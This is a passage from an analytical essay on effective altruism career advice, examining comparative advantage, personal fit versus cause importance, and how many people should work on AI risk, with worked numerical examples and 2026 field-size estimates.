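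An adviser also has to track shortages of people in the field separately from gaps in the community's portfolio. Many people who work on AI risk have no connection with effective altruism, and the leaders surveyed in 2024 strongly agreed that the field should include many more such people. If they filled most of the useful positions, another effective altruist in AI would add less value, even if the community was still below its target. The field could also still badly need people after AI had passed its planned share of the community.

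Even a direct question about the margin can produce unclear answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports how 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk answered when asked whether their field should put more or fewer resources into particular problems "on the current margin". On average, they leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2) and clearly towards more for preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI (+0.78). The negative average came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032.

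A commenter under the results suggested that respondents had understood the question in two ways. Some may have taken it to ask which areas should grow, which allows an answer of "more" for everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so more for one area meant less for another. Under the second reading, a vote for "fewer" implies only that someone already in the field would do more good elsewhere, not that an additional person would be wasted there.

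These uncertainties may not matter much to someone choosing a career. Todd wrote that the portfolio should play only a "minor role" in the decision, compared with factors such as personal fit and the skills a job would build. One person hardly changes the community's distribution across causes, and a very good opportunity in an overfilled cause can be better than a poor one in an underfilled cause. The distribution matters much more to an organisation that advises thousands of people.

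## What comparative advantage means

A community that knew how many people each cause needed would still have to decide who should work on which. Defenders' second reply is that comparative advantage determines this. But economists, 80,000 Hours and ordinary speakers mean different things by the term. In 80,000 Hours' worked example, applying the economists' definition would put each person in the opposite job.

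### The textbook idea

A person has a *comparative advantage* over someone else in an activity if they can do it at a lower *opportunity cost*, meaning they give up less of the alternative. A person has an *absolute advantage* if they produce more in the same time.

Suppose Ana can pick 12 apples or 6 oranges in an hour, while Leo can pick 3 of either. Ana has an absolute advantage in both. But Ana gives up two apples for each orange she picks, while Leo gives up only one, so Leo has a comparative advantage in oranges and Ana has one in apples. If they each divide an hour equally between the two fruits, they pick 7.5 apples and 4.5 oranges in total. If Leo picks only oranges and Ana spends 45 minutes on apples and 15 on oranges, they pick 9 apples and still have 4.5 oranges.

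The idea comes from David Ricardo's theory of international trade, which is about 200 years old. Costinot and Vogel (2015), in *Beyond Ricardo*, write the condition for England to have a comparative advantage over Portugal in cloth as an inequality between ratios:

(English cloth per worker) / (English wine per worker) ≥ (Portuguese cloth per worker) / (Portuguese wine per worker)

Because only the ratios matter, the condition can hold even if Portuguese workers produce more of both goods. Counting wine in bottles instead of barrels also makes no difference.

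A person's comparative advantage depends on whom they are compared with. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* gives the example of a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. She has a comparative advantage in programming compared with most of the world, but may have one in management compared with the other programmers at her company.

### Why it isn't "what I'm best at"

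People often say "my comparative advantage" to mean whatever they do best. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, Ben West (2022) describes conversations with potential recruits to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement. Some reasoned that they should stay in their current jobs because they were the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database, and effective altruist organisations had no use for this skill.

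West objects that they considered the supply of labour but ignored demand. The world may need a slightly below-average graphic designer at one organisation more than it needs the best optimiser of an obscure database at another. West advises people to apply anyway and let the hiring manager decide, because applicants rarely know who else is available. In West's experience, the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

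Defenders of the AI advice can make the same mistake. Someone who has spent ten years on farmed-animal welfare probably has a comparative advantage there over a machine-learning engineer. That is a reason for the engineer to move into AI before the animal specialist does, but it doesn't show that the specialist should stay in animal welfare, because AI may need both of them. How many people should move depends on what each cause needs.

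### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours explains how it uses the term "comparative advantage" with an example of two people, Carlie and Dave, who are choosing between research and outreach. The numbers in the example are units of impact.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both roles have unlimited places, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. Neither needs to know anything about the other, because each takes the job in which they would have more impact if they ignored coordination, which 80,000 Hours calls their *single-player advantage*.

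Now suppose that a second person in either role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should do research, even though he would be worse at it than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie.

80,000 Hours therefore says that Dave has a comparative advantage in research. It defines a person's comparative advantage as their highest-impact job "taking account of the possibility of coordination". In its example, Carlie would give up five units of impact by doing research instead of outreach, whereas Dave would give up only three.

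By the textbook economic definition, however, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research and Dave has it in outreach. Carlie could produce 7 units of outreach in the time she takes to produce 2 of research, so she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4. Assigning them work on this basis would produce 6 units instead of 8.

| Concept | Carlie | Dave |
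|---|---|---|
| Absolute advantage | Both roles | Neither |
| Single-player advantage | Outreach | Outreach |
| Better personal fit, compared with the other | Research | Outreach |
| Textbook comparative advantage | Research | Outreach |
| Comparative advantage as 80,000 Hours defines it, with one place in each role | Outreach | Research |

Personal fit and textbook comparative advantage match here because, with only two people and two jobs, comparing their relative productivity in each job is equivalent to comparing opportunity costs. Dave is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so outreach is both his better personal fit and his comparative advantage. When 80,000 Hours says that comparative advantage can require someone to take a job with worse personal fit, it is using its own definition.

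### Differences and ratios

The textbook calculation shows how to get a given amount of research while giving up the least outreach. Suppose the pair needed exactly one unit of research and could divide their time however they liked. Carlie could produce it in half her time, which would leave the pair with 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 units of outreach. Dave would need all of his time, which would leave them with 7. So Carlie should do the research, as the textbook calculation implies.

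80,000 Hours' example instead has places to fill, and whoever takes the research place works there full time. Carlie would add 2 units there but give up 7, a net loss of 5. Dave would add 1 and give up 4, a net loss of 3. The community loses less by giving the place to Dave. In general, when impacts add up and each role has one place, Carlie should do outreach if:

(Carlie's outreach − Carlie's research) > (Dave's outreach − Dave's research)

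Here, 7 − 2 is greater than 4 − 1. The textbook condition would compare 7/2 with 4/1 and give the opposite answer.

Economists know this result from *assignment models*, which describe how to match workers with jobs. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, explains a 1957 model by Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann in which each firm takes exactly one worker. One of his examples has the same structure as Carlie and Dave's. The first worker would produce 1 unit at firm A or 9 at firm B, and the second would produce 2 or 11. Total output is highest, at 12, when the first worker is at firm A and the second is at firm B, even though the ratios give the first worker a comparative advantage at firm B. If both could work at firm B, they would produce 20.

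Heckman concludes that "Neither absolute nor comparative advantage is the controlling principle" in this model. The more general principle is opportunity cost, which here means what is given up by putting a person in a particular place. 80,000 Hours' reasoning about Carlie and Dave is therefore sound, but economists usually wouldn't call it comparative advantage.

Ratios do determine the better assignment when outputs multiply, as they might if research and outreach were each worthless without the other. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research would then produce 7 × 1 = 7, while the reverse, the textbook assignment, would produce 2 × 4 = 8. The table uses the same four numbers to show the results of several rules for combining the pair's work. R is their total research and O is their total outreach.

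| How the work combines | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R + O, unlimited places | 8 | 6 | **11** |
| R + O, one useful place in each role | **8** | 6 | 7 at most |
| √R + √O (diminishing returns) | **3.65** | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| R × O (complementary roles) | 7 | **8** | 0 |
| R² + O² (increasing returns) | 50 | 20 | **121** |

In an appendix, 80,000 Hours tries rules like these, but gives Dave 3 units of outreach instead of 4. Dave then gives up only 3 units of outreach per unit of research, while Carlie gives up 3.5, so the differences and the ratios both favour putting Dave in research. 80,000 Hours can therefore report that the example "still works" when outputs multiply, but it doesn't work with the main article's numbers.

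### Larger groups

In a large field, the textbook ratios can matter again. A. D. Roy's classic 1951 model describes how workers choose between hunting and fishing. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, credits Roy with the first formal account of workers sorting themselves by comparative advantage. Each worker takes the occupation that pays them more, so they hunt if the ratio of their hunting skill to their fishing skill is high enough, given what each kind of work pays. The best hunter may therefore fish, if they are better still at fishing.

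Suppose Carlie and Dave are two workers in a large population, and the value of a unit of outreach falls as the field fills up while the value of a unit of research stays the same. Carlie should switch to research once outreach has lost about 71% of its value, because her 7 units of outreach are then worth less than her 2 units of research. Dave should stay in outreach until it has lost 75%. So Carlie should move first, which is the opposite of the result when each role had one place.

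The size of the group alone can change who should do research. If total value is √R + √O and there are two people, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research. With 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, the best arrangement puts about ten Carlies in research and everyone else in outreach, for a total of 20.60. Filling the research roles with Daves instead would produce at most 20.31. In the group of two, moving Carlie to research removes most of the outreach, but in the group of 60, one person's move hardly changes the value of a unit of outreach, so the community should get its research from whoever gives up the least outreach per unit of research.

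Michael Sattinger worked on models of both kinds. His *Comparative Advantage and the Distributions of Earnings and Abilities* (1975) models the allocation of workers to tasks using the time each grade of worker needs for a task of given difficulty. His 1979 model matches one worker to each firm. *Notes on “Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings”* (Heckman 2016) gives a short proof that if the gain from having a better worker is larger at a better-equipped firm, the best workers should go to the best-equipped firms. Carlie belongs in outreach for a similar reason, since she outperforms Dave by three units there and by only one in research.

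Dupuy's *The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change* shows that these two kinds of model predict different levels of wage inequality, even when they assume the same abilities, tasks and productivity.

The right model for AI careers depends on what is scarce. If an AI policy group has one senior post to fill, the community should compare candidates by the difference between what they would add in that post and what they would add elsewhere. If hundreds of people can find useful work in a field, and each slightly lowers the value of the next, the ratio between those two amounts is a better guide. So "follow your comparative advantage" can favour different people for AI work, depending on which situation the speaker has in mind.

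### When the idea matters

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which a person's comparative advantage, in its sense, is likely to differ from their single-player advantage.

First, the roles must have diminishing returns or complement each other. 80,000 Hours illustrates complementarity with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, who can either do direct work or earn to give. A Carlie produces 3 units of value in direct work or earns $4 to donate, whereas a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other ten Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn the money, even though each Carlie would earn twice as much. The textbook definition gives the same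 answer this time, because a Dave gives up half a unit of direct work for each dollar earned, while a Carlie gives up three-quarters of a unit.

The second condition is that people respond to one another. Suppose Dave will do outreach whatever happens, and each role has room for only one useful worker. 80,000 Hours concludes that Carlie should do research, where she adds 2 units, because a second outreach worker would add nothing. This assumes that Dave keeps the outreach job. If the employer would hire Carlie instead, the total would be 7 even if Dave then did nothing useful, compared with 6 if Carlie did research. So Carlie also needs to know whether the employer would choose her over Dave.

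Responsiveness depends on whether people hear what the community needs, are willing to act on it, and agree about what is best. Someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated won't move into AI to fill a gap there, and someone who thinks only AI risk matters won't leave AI to fill a gap in global health.

Finally, there must be a mismatch between the community's skills and its needs. If half the roles are in research and half in operations, and the members' skills are split the same way, everyone can do the work that suits them. If 70% are suited to research, some of the extra 20% should probably work in operations. 80,000 Hours expects such mismatches in effective altruism, which has unusual needs and a far higher proportion of philosophers than the general population. A good philosopher may therefore add less by doing philosophy there than they would in a community with few philosophers.

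But coordination can matter even when people have the same skills. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours considers two people who would each produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach. If each role has only one place, one of them should do research, because 2 units are better than nothing. By the textbook definition, neither has a comparative advantage, because their opportunity costs are identical. All the benefit comes from not crowding into the same role. Defenders who credit comparative advantage with spreading people across causes may therefore often be describing diminishing returns.

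80,000 Hours thinks, though it is unsure, that comparative advantage may matter less in large populations than in small groups and teams, because returns diminish so little at the margin in large populations. If so, the second reply is weaker when applied to a large field. A reader who is one of thousands should pick the option with the highest current value, much as Carlie and Dave do when places are unlimited. Nearly everyone who reads the same ranking may then choose AI.

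### Working out your own

Even when the conditions hold, people may struggle to identify their comparative advantage. They can estimate their personal fit just by knowing where they stand among others in a field, but to find their comparative advantage they also need to know how well other members of the community would do in every job any of them might take.

80,000 Hours therefore advises readers to first rank roles by single-player advantage, then adjust the ranking if they have evidence about comparative advantage. The stronger the evidence, the bigger the adjustment should be.

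The easiest case is two people who know each other and are considering the same two roles. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt each considered running the organisation or earning to give to support it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and that Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job, although earning to give might have been his best option had he been choosing alone.

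More often, at least three people are involved, and they may not know one another. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much better one would be than the next-best candidate, and what that candidate would do if not hired, to estimate the kind of response that mattered for Amy and Bob. A candidate can put a number on this by asking how large a yearly donation the employer would value as much as hiring them.

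Friends are a poor comparison group. Someone whose friends are all excellent programmers may wrongly conclude that programming isn't their comparative advantage, when the wider community is short of programmers. People interested in AI often belong to both the AI safety field and effective altruism, and the same skill can be common in one and rare in the other. 80,000 Hours suggests weighting each community by how far one shares its aims and how responsive it is.

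### Who makes the assignment happen?

In a market, prices can bring about the best assignment without anyone planning it. Heckman's 2023 notes include a proof, for the assignment model, that some set of wages will always support the best match between workers and firms, assuming perfect certainty and no transaction costs. Suppose one organisation needs an outreach worker and another needs a researcher, and that Carlie's wage is 3 and Dave's is 0.5, in the same units as their output.

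| | Output minus wage if it hires Carlie | Output minus wage if it hires Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach organisation | 7 − 3 = **4** | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Research organisation | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = **0.5** |

The outreach organisation prefers Carlie and the research organisation prefers Dave, which is the best assignment. Each organisation needs to know only the wages and what each worker would produce for it, so nobody has to calculate anyone's comparative advantage.

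Charities can't rely on this mechanism, because a charity that prevents a disaster or a death doesn't earn revenue equal to the value of doing so. 80,000 Hours says that people could simply take the best-paid job if there were an efficient market for impact, but that no such market exists on a significant scale. People who want to do good must coordinate in other ways, such as by talking to each other, consulting surveys or asking hiring managers.

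The second reply depends on these substitutes working well enough. Comparative advantage, in 80,000 Hours' sense, describes the assignment that a coordinated community would choose, but it doesn't show that any actual community will reach it.

Carlie and Dave could still choose badly if they both read that outreach is the most valuable work and went into it. They would produce 7 units if Carlie got the only useful place and 4 if Dave did. Dave's comparative advantage in research would not prevent this unless he found out about it and was willing to act on it, or an employer steered him into research.

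## When differences in ability outweigh differences between causes

Suppose the coordination problem were solved, so that everyone in a community knew where they would do the most good and went there. Defenders of the AI advice expect such a community to spread out across causes, because people's abilities differ so much. How far it would spread depends on the size of those differences relative to the gap in value between work on AI and work on other causes.

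### The rule

Take a unit of good work to be what a typical worker in a field achieves in a year. Let k be the value of one more unit in AI divided by the value of one more unit elsewhere. Someone who would do x units a year in AI and y units a year elsewhere does more good elsewhere if:

y > k × x, or equivalently y / x > k

So a person should work elsewhere only if they are more than k times as productive there. An economist who could do the work of four typical people in animal welfare, but of only one in AI, should choose animal welfare if k is 3 and AI if k is 10. (This applies to large fields. For a single senior post, the differences that decided Carlie and Dave's case would matter instead.)

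80,000 Hours' older article *Personal fit* gives an example with k = 2. Someone expects to be average in option A but in the top 30% in option B, where the top 30% produce twice as much as the average worker. Option B can then be better even if A is up to twice as valuable for an average person.

A Forum post, *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness*, takes the same reasoning to an extreme. If cause A is more than a million times better than cause B, someone whose work on B does as much good as donating $100 million a year to it should instead take a minimum-wage job and give $100 a year to A. The author doubts that causes differ by nearly that much, and concludes that people should consider fit. One commenter objected that this skips the range that matters, since a difference of 100 or 1,000 times would already outweigh most differences in fit.

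### A hypothetical population

The number of people the rule sends elsewhere depends on how the ratio y/x varies from person to person. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the typical person is equally productive in AI and elsewhere, so the median ratio is 1. Suppose also that the ratio is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that one standard deviation is a factor of 3. About two-thirds of people then have a ratio between 1/3 and 3. The share who should work elsewhere is:

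share = 1 − Φ(ln k / ln 3)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If k is 3, a person must be at least one standard deviation above the median to belong elsewhere. About 16% of people are, or roughly 1,600 in a community of 10,000. If k is 10, the threshold is 2.1 standard deviations, and about 2% of people meet it, or roughly 180 in the same community. If k is 100, the threshold is 4.2 standard deviations, and only about one person in 70,000 meets it, so probably nobody in the community does.

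The result is very sensitive to the spread:

| One standard deviation of the ratio | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 6% | 1 in 2,200 | Practically nobody |
| Factor of 3 | 16% | 2% | 1 in 70,000 |
| Factor of 5 | 25% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Factor of 10 | 32% | 16% | 2% |

The typical person might also be better suited to other work. If the median ratio were 3 instead of 1, the effect would be the same as dividing k by 3. With a spread of 3 and k = 10, the share who should work elsewhere would rise from 2% to 14%.

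A log-normal ratio also implies that everyone could do at least some good in AI. But some people might achieve nothing there, and a commenter on the Forum post warned that people in work that doesn't suit them can easily do harm, especially where existential risks are concerned. Such people shouldn't do AI work themselves, however large k is, so if they made up 5% of the community, at least 5% should stay out of it even at k = 100. When k is large, the share who should do AI work therefore depends almost entirely on how many people would do no good in it.

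Donating reduces that number, since people who can't do useful AI work can still fund it. At k = 100, a person does more good by donating than by working in the other cause if the donation buys more than one unit of AI work for every 100 units they would have produced there.

### How large is k?

Most of 80,000 Hours' published figures compare its top problems with the causes people usually support. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its current career guide, says that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact more than 100 times. But a reader deciding between AI and malaria has already ruled out the less effective causes in that comparison, so their k is smaller.

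80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* suggests that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might multiply a person's impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from global poverty to existential risk might multiply it by another 10 to 100. If AI is typical of existential risks, k would be between 10 and 100 when the alternative is global poverty. It could be much lower when the alternative is preventing pandemics. 80,000 Hours often encourages biologists to work on pandemics because they are better suited to that work, which makes sense only if their advantage there is greater than k.

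80,000 Hours has also published much larger gaps between problems. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours says that its scores imply gaps of up to 10,000 times, but that it doesn't believe the real differences are so large. An extreme score may be a mistake, and the future is so unpredictable that work on less pressing problems may turn out to be very useful.

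The same framework scores personal fit from 0 to 4, and every two points represent a factor of ten. Someone who could be a world leader in a field therefore counts for 100 times as much as someone with no relevant skills or motivation. On this scale, even perfect fit for another cause couldn't make up for a more than 100-fold difference between problems.

Uncertainty about which cause is better can make k much smaller. A commenter on the post about astronomical differences imagined being 55% confident that cause A is a million times as good as cause B, and 45% confident of the reverse. The commenter put A's expected advantage at 100,000 times. But if the worse cause is worth 1 unit and the better one a million in both scenarios, A's expected value is about 550,000 and B's is about 450,000, so k is about 1.2. People who believe that causes differ enormously can therefore still have good reason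 to follow their abilities if they are unsure which cause is best.

### How much does individual performance vary?

In ordinary jobs, performance varies less than the hypothetical example assumes. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

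These figures describe differences between people in the same job, but the k rule depends on how much better one person would do in one job than in another. A rough conversion assumes that output in two highly complex jobs is log-normal and that ability in one is unrelated to ability in the other. One standard deviation of the ratio between a person's outputs in the two jobs is then a factor of about 1.9, and about 4% of people should work elsewhere at k = 3. But people who are good at one complex job are often good at another. If the correlation between the two (measured in logarithms) were 0.5, the factor would fall to about 1.6 and the share to under 1%.

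Performance varies much more in some fields. In their research review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% account for between 4% and over 80% of total output in fields with many outliers, compared with 3% to 3.7% in simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier. Among scientists with long careers, the most-cited 1% receive about 7% of all citations. The same conversion gives a spread of about 3.3 for two unrelated fields, close to the hypothetical factor of 3. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of total value, which would imply a spread of nearly 90. With a spread that wide, about 30% of people should work elsewhere even at k = 10.

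Citations and company values exaggerate differences in ability, though. A Forum commenter on the review *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that books and research papers compete in winner-takes-most markets, where being slightly better can make someone far more successful. Luck also matters, and 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) compares its effect to that of a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance but the winnings are extremely unequal.

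Luck can't guide a career choice, because people have to choose before they know how they will perform. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, even the best tests that employers use correlate at only about 0.4 with later job performance. If people could predict their own ratios equally well, a true spread of 3 would shrink to about 1.6 in their predictions. At k = 3, 16% of people would do more good elsewhere, but only about 0.6% could tell in advance.

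Better information is sometimes available. Daniel and Todd report that scientists' past citations predict their future citations and awards, and that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later achievement in mathematics. A commenter on their review cited a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee, in which 55% of the highest-rated inventions became commercial successes and none of the lowest-rated did. People can also learn about their own abilities by trying the work, so the second reply should hold better for experienced workers than for students.

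Labour economists have a more direct estimate of how much one person's talent varies between occupations. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) used American census data to study how barriers facing women and black men affected the economy. In their main model, each person has a separate, random level of talent for each of 67 occupations, including work at home. The lower the parameter θ (theta), the more those levels tend to differ. The spread of wages within occupations gave an estimate of 1.52, and the response of men's employment to wages gave 2.57. Hsieh and colleagues used 2 as a compromise.

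The supplement to the published version, *Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019), gives a formula for the share of people who choose each occupation. With only two options, one of which rewards a unit of work k times as well, the share who choose the other is:

share = 1 / (1 + k^θ)

If θ is 2, the share is 10% at k = 3, 1% at k = 10 and 0.01% at k = 100. If θ is 1.52, the shares are 16%, 3% and 0.09%. For small values of k, these results are close to the hypothetical ones. At k = 100 they are many times larger, because extreme talents are more common in this model, but they are still fewer than one person in a thousand. The model probably overstates how many should work elsewhere, since it assumes that talent for one occupation is unrelated to talent for another.

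Differences in experience and seniority can be larger than differences in talent. 80,000 Hours once advised someone choosing between a senior position in international development policy and an entry-level one in emerging technology policy. It judged that this person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior position, which also suited them better. It therefore recommended that position over AI, and the rule gives the same answer for any k below 100. A student has no senior position to give up, so fewer students than mid-career professionals will have a good reason to stay out of AI.

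### How many people are unsuited to AI work?

Some supporters of the AI advice think the number is small. The Forum post that urged longtermists to work on AI, and called poor fit "pretty rare", applied the argument even to most longtermists with a background in biology. It listed ways to help that included community building, coaching, design, politics and writing realistic fiction about AGI. In a comment, its author put the share of longtermists who should work on AI at 95%, assuming that returns would not diminish for the first few thousand people. With a spread of 3, that share corresponds to a k of about 6. 80,000 Hours makes the point more cautiously, saying on its ranking page that there are "many, many ways to contribute" to a problem and that people shouldn't rule themselves out because they lack one obvious qualification.

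The range of roles in AI makes it easier to find one that fits, but other causes also need managers, writers, researchers and fundraisers. If AI offered ten kinds of role and the alternatives together offered only one, then under the formula with θ = 2 and k = 3, about 1% of people would work elsewhere. If the alternatives together also offered ten, the share would return to 10%. So the argument works only if AI needs a wider range of skills than all the other causes together.

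Another Forum post argued that most people early in their careers should at least try technical AI safety research for a few months. At the time, only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time. The author reasoned that people can't know whether they would be very good at something until they try it, so they should first try whatever would be most valuable if they turned out to be good at it. The author was about 70% confident that more than half of people early in their careers should try the research, but made exceptions for those with weak quantitative skills or an unusually good opportunity elsewhere.

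This advice is sensible if people can foresee little about their own abilities, since a few months of testing takes far less time than a career in the wrong field. But it only covers what to try first, and many people could follow it and later leave AI safety.

In May 2023 the author withdrew the conclusion. Governance now seemed more tractable than before, and technical research less tractable. The author now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, apart from those with outstanding talent for technical research or a very strong fit for something else. The author still endorsed the rule of choosing the most important work unless differences in fit outweigh differences in importance. To illustrate that rule, the original post had supposed that technical research was more than ten times as valuable as policy or philosophy.

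On the other side, a Forum commenter wrote that many people should not work on AI safety because they have over 400 times as much traction on problems 400 times smaller. The 400 was clearly a loose example, and the reasoning follows the k rule. But "many" is hard to defend on the evidence about ability. With a spread of 3, about one person in 40 million has a ratio above 400, and in the labour economists' model with θ = 2, one in 160,000 does. The claim is more plausible for people who already hold influential positions elsewhere, or who could do almost nothing useful in AI.

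Brewer, in *Two views on impact*, a personal draft from March 2026, sets out both sides without choosing between them. One view is that people should narrow their options to a set of reasonable causes and then follow their abilities and interests, because differences in importance of up to ten times "can easily be outweighed" by how well someone performs. The table supports this for a gap of two or three times, but performance would have to vary far more than it does in most jobs to outweigh a gap of ten times. The opposing view is that it would be surprising if the work people most enjoy were also where they do the most good. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* describes people who already cared about climate change or gender equality and mistakenly treated their motivation as proof that they would have the most impact there.

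A commenter raised a different objection under a Forum post proposing that people sometimes work on causes they don't consider the most important. The commenter complained that 80,000 Hours had moved from recommending consultancy to recommending research, and imagined the organisation answering that it had always told people to consider personal fit. The commenter replied that if fit determines which career someone should choose, there is no point in making more specific recommendations.

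Under the k rule, the ranking of causes can affect the choice as well as fit. In the hypothetical population, everyone with a ratio between 1 and k is better at other work but should still choose AI because it is more important. They make up 34% of people at k = 3 and 48% at k = 10. The ranking becomes almost irrelevant only if k is close to 1. The objection is much stronger against a defender who answers every criticism of the ranking by appealing to fit without saying how good the fit elsewhere must be.

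### What happens as AI fills up

So far k has been fixed, but diminishing returns lower it as people move into AI. In the earlier example of 2,000 people joining an AI field of 10,000, a k of 10 would drop to about 8.3, and the share who should work elsewhere would rise from 1.8% to 2.7%. For that share to reach 16%, k would have to fall to 3, which would require the amount of AI work to more than triple if nothing changed elsewhere.

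In a closed community, where other causes lose the people AI gains, the effect is much larger. Suppose the earlier model of 2,000 people, with a weight of 3 for AI and 1 for other causes, now counts the work people produce instead of the number of workers. If talent follows the labour economists' model with θ = 2, the community does best with 1,500 people in AI and 500 elsewhere. At that split, k has fallen to √3, or about 1.7, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% of people elsewhere.

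The best split was also 1,500 and 500 when everyone had the same abilities. In this model, differences in ability affect who should work elsewhere but not how many people should. The exact match depends on logarithmic returns and the assumed distribution of talent.

Sorting by ability is still very useful. Compared with assigning people to the same 2,000 places at random, it makes the average AI worker 15% more productive and the average worker elsewhere twice as productive. These gains are probably overestimates because the model treats talents as unrelated, but they are a good reason to care about comparative advantage even if it doesn't change the size of each cause.

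### The dilemma and a way out

The second reply, that people with a comparative advantage elsewhere will work elsewhere, is therefore nearly empty if k is very large, because almost everyone who can contribute to AI should then do so. If k is small, many people should work elsewhere, but AI work is then only a few times as valuable as the alternatives, which weakens the case for concentrating advice on it.

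In the hypothetical population, differences in ability alone justify more than half of the people working elsewhere only if k is below 1, meaning an extra unit of AI work is worth less than a unit of other work. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* suggests that perhaps 50% of the community should focus on the top issues, 30% on secondary ones, and 20% on 30 or more other areas. Its reasons for this split, such as diminishing returns and the value of exploring new areas, are separate from the claim that people are good at different things.

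Defenders can answer the dilemma by pointing out that k is a marginal value and varies from role to role. One more founder of a badly needed AI policy group may be worth far more than one more founder elsewhere, while one more applicant for a crowded junior post may add very little. Each reader should use the k of the best AI role they could realistically get. The following example, again hypothetical, groups 1,000 readers by the roles open to them and keeps the spread of 3.

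| AI roles open to the reader | Readers | k | Readers who should work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Good | 250 | 5 | 18 |
| Crowded | 700 | 1 | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.45 on average | 368 |

About 37% of these readers should work outside AI. If they all faced the average k of 3.45, that share would be only 13%. If all 1,000 were typical workers and went into AI, the 300 with exceptional or good roles would produce about 80% of the value. So an adviser can be right to concentrate on AI even though more than a third of its readers should do something else.

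This is a good answer in theory, but it requires defenders to use the same k throughout. If they tell a reader who can choose only among crowded roles that AI is 100 times as important, they can't also tell critics that such readers will choose other causes, because a reader who believes AI is that important has almost no reason to leave it.

The answer also makes the ranking of causes less useful to the 700 readers with crowded roles, who need an adviser or a hiring manager to tell them that their k is about 1. A role's k can also change, as the author who switched from technical research to governance found. In this example, the 368 people who should work elsewhere would get little help from an adviser that had stopped investigating other careers.

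## What one more person adds to AI risk work in 2026

The marginal reply depends on AI risk work being so short of people that one more would do more good there than almost anywhere else. In 2026 the evidence supports this fairly well for people who can supervise research, run an organisation's operations or give out grants. The evidence is much weaker for a typical student applying to a research fellowship, because many capable students are already applying.

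### How many people already work on it

80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people working on AI risk worldwide. One researcher's narrower estimate from 2025 is about 1,100 full-time equivalents at AI safety organisations, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total appears to have grown by about 40% a year. Better counting probably explains some of this growth. The 2025 data also raised the estimates for earlier years, and on those data the technical workforce grew by only about 21% a year.

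The estimate has errors in both directions. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there put the number at about 18. It has 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where someone thought that perhaps a quarter of those worked on relevant questions. The list also omits some Chinese groups, and researchers who work on safety without using the label.

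Other estimates don't settle how many people work in the field. Organisers of training programmes estimate that there are a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, lists a reliable headcount for 2026 as missing.

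For someone choosing a career today, uncertainty about the field's size matters less than its growth rate. With logarithmic returns, 500 extra people would lower the value of the next one by about 31% in a field of 1,100 and by 5% in a field of 10,000. Neither drop would cancel a threefold advantage over other causes. But a field that grows by 40% a year triples in a little over three years, and one that grows by 21% triples in just under six. Tripling would eliminate the threefold advantage if nothing else changed, but other things are changing too, above all the amount of money and the abilities of AI systems.

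### Money and the people who give it out

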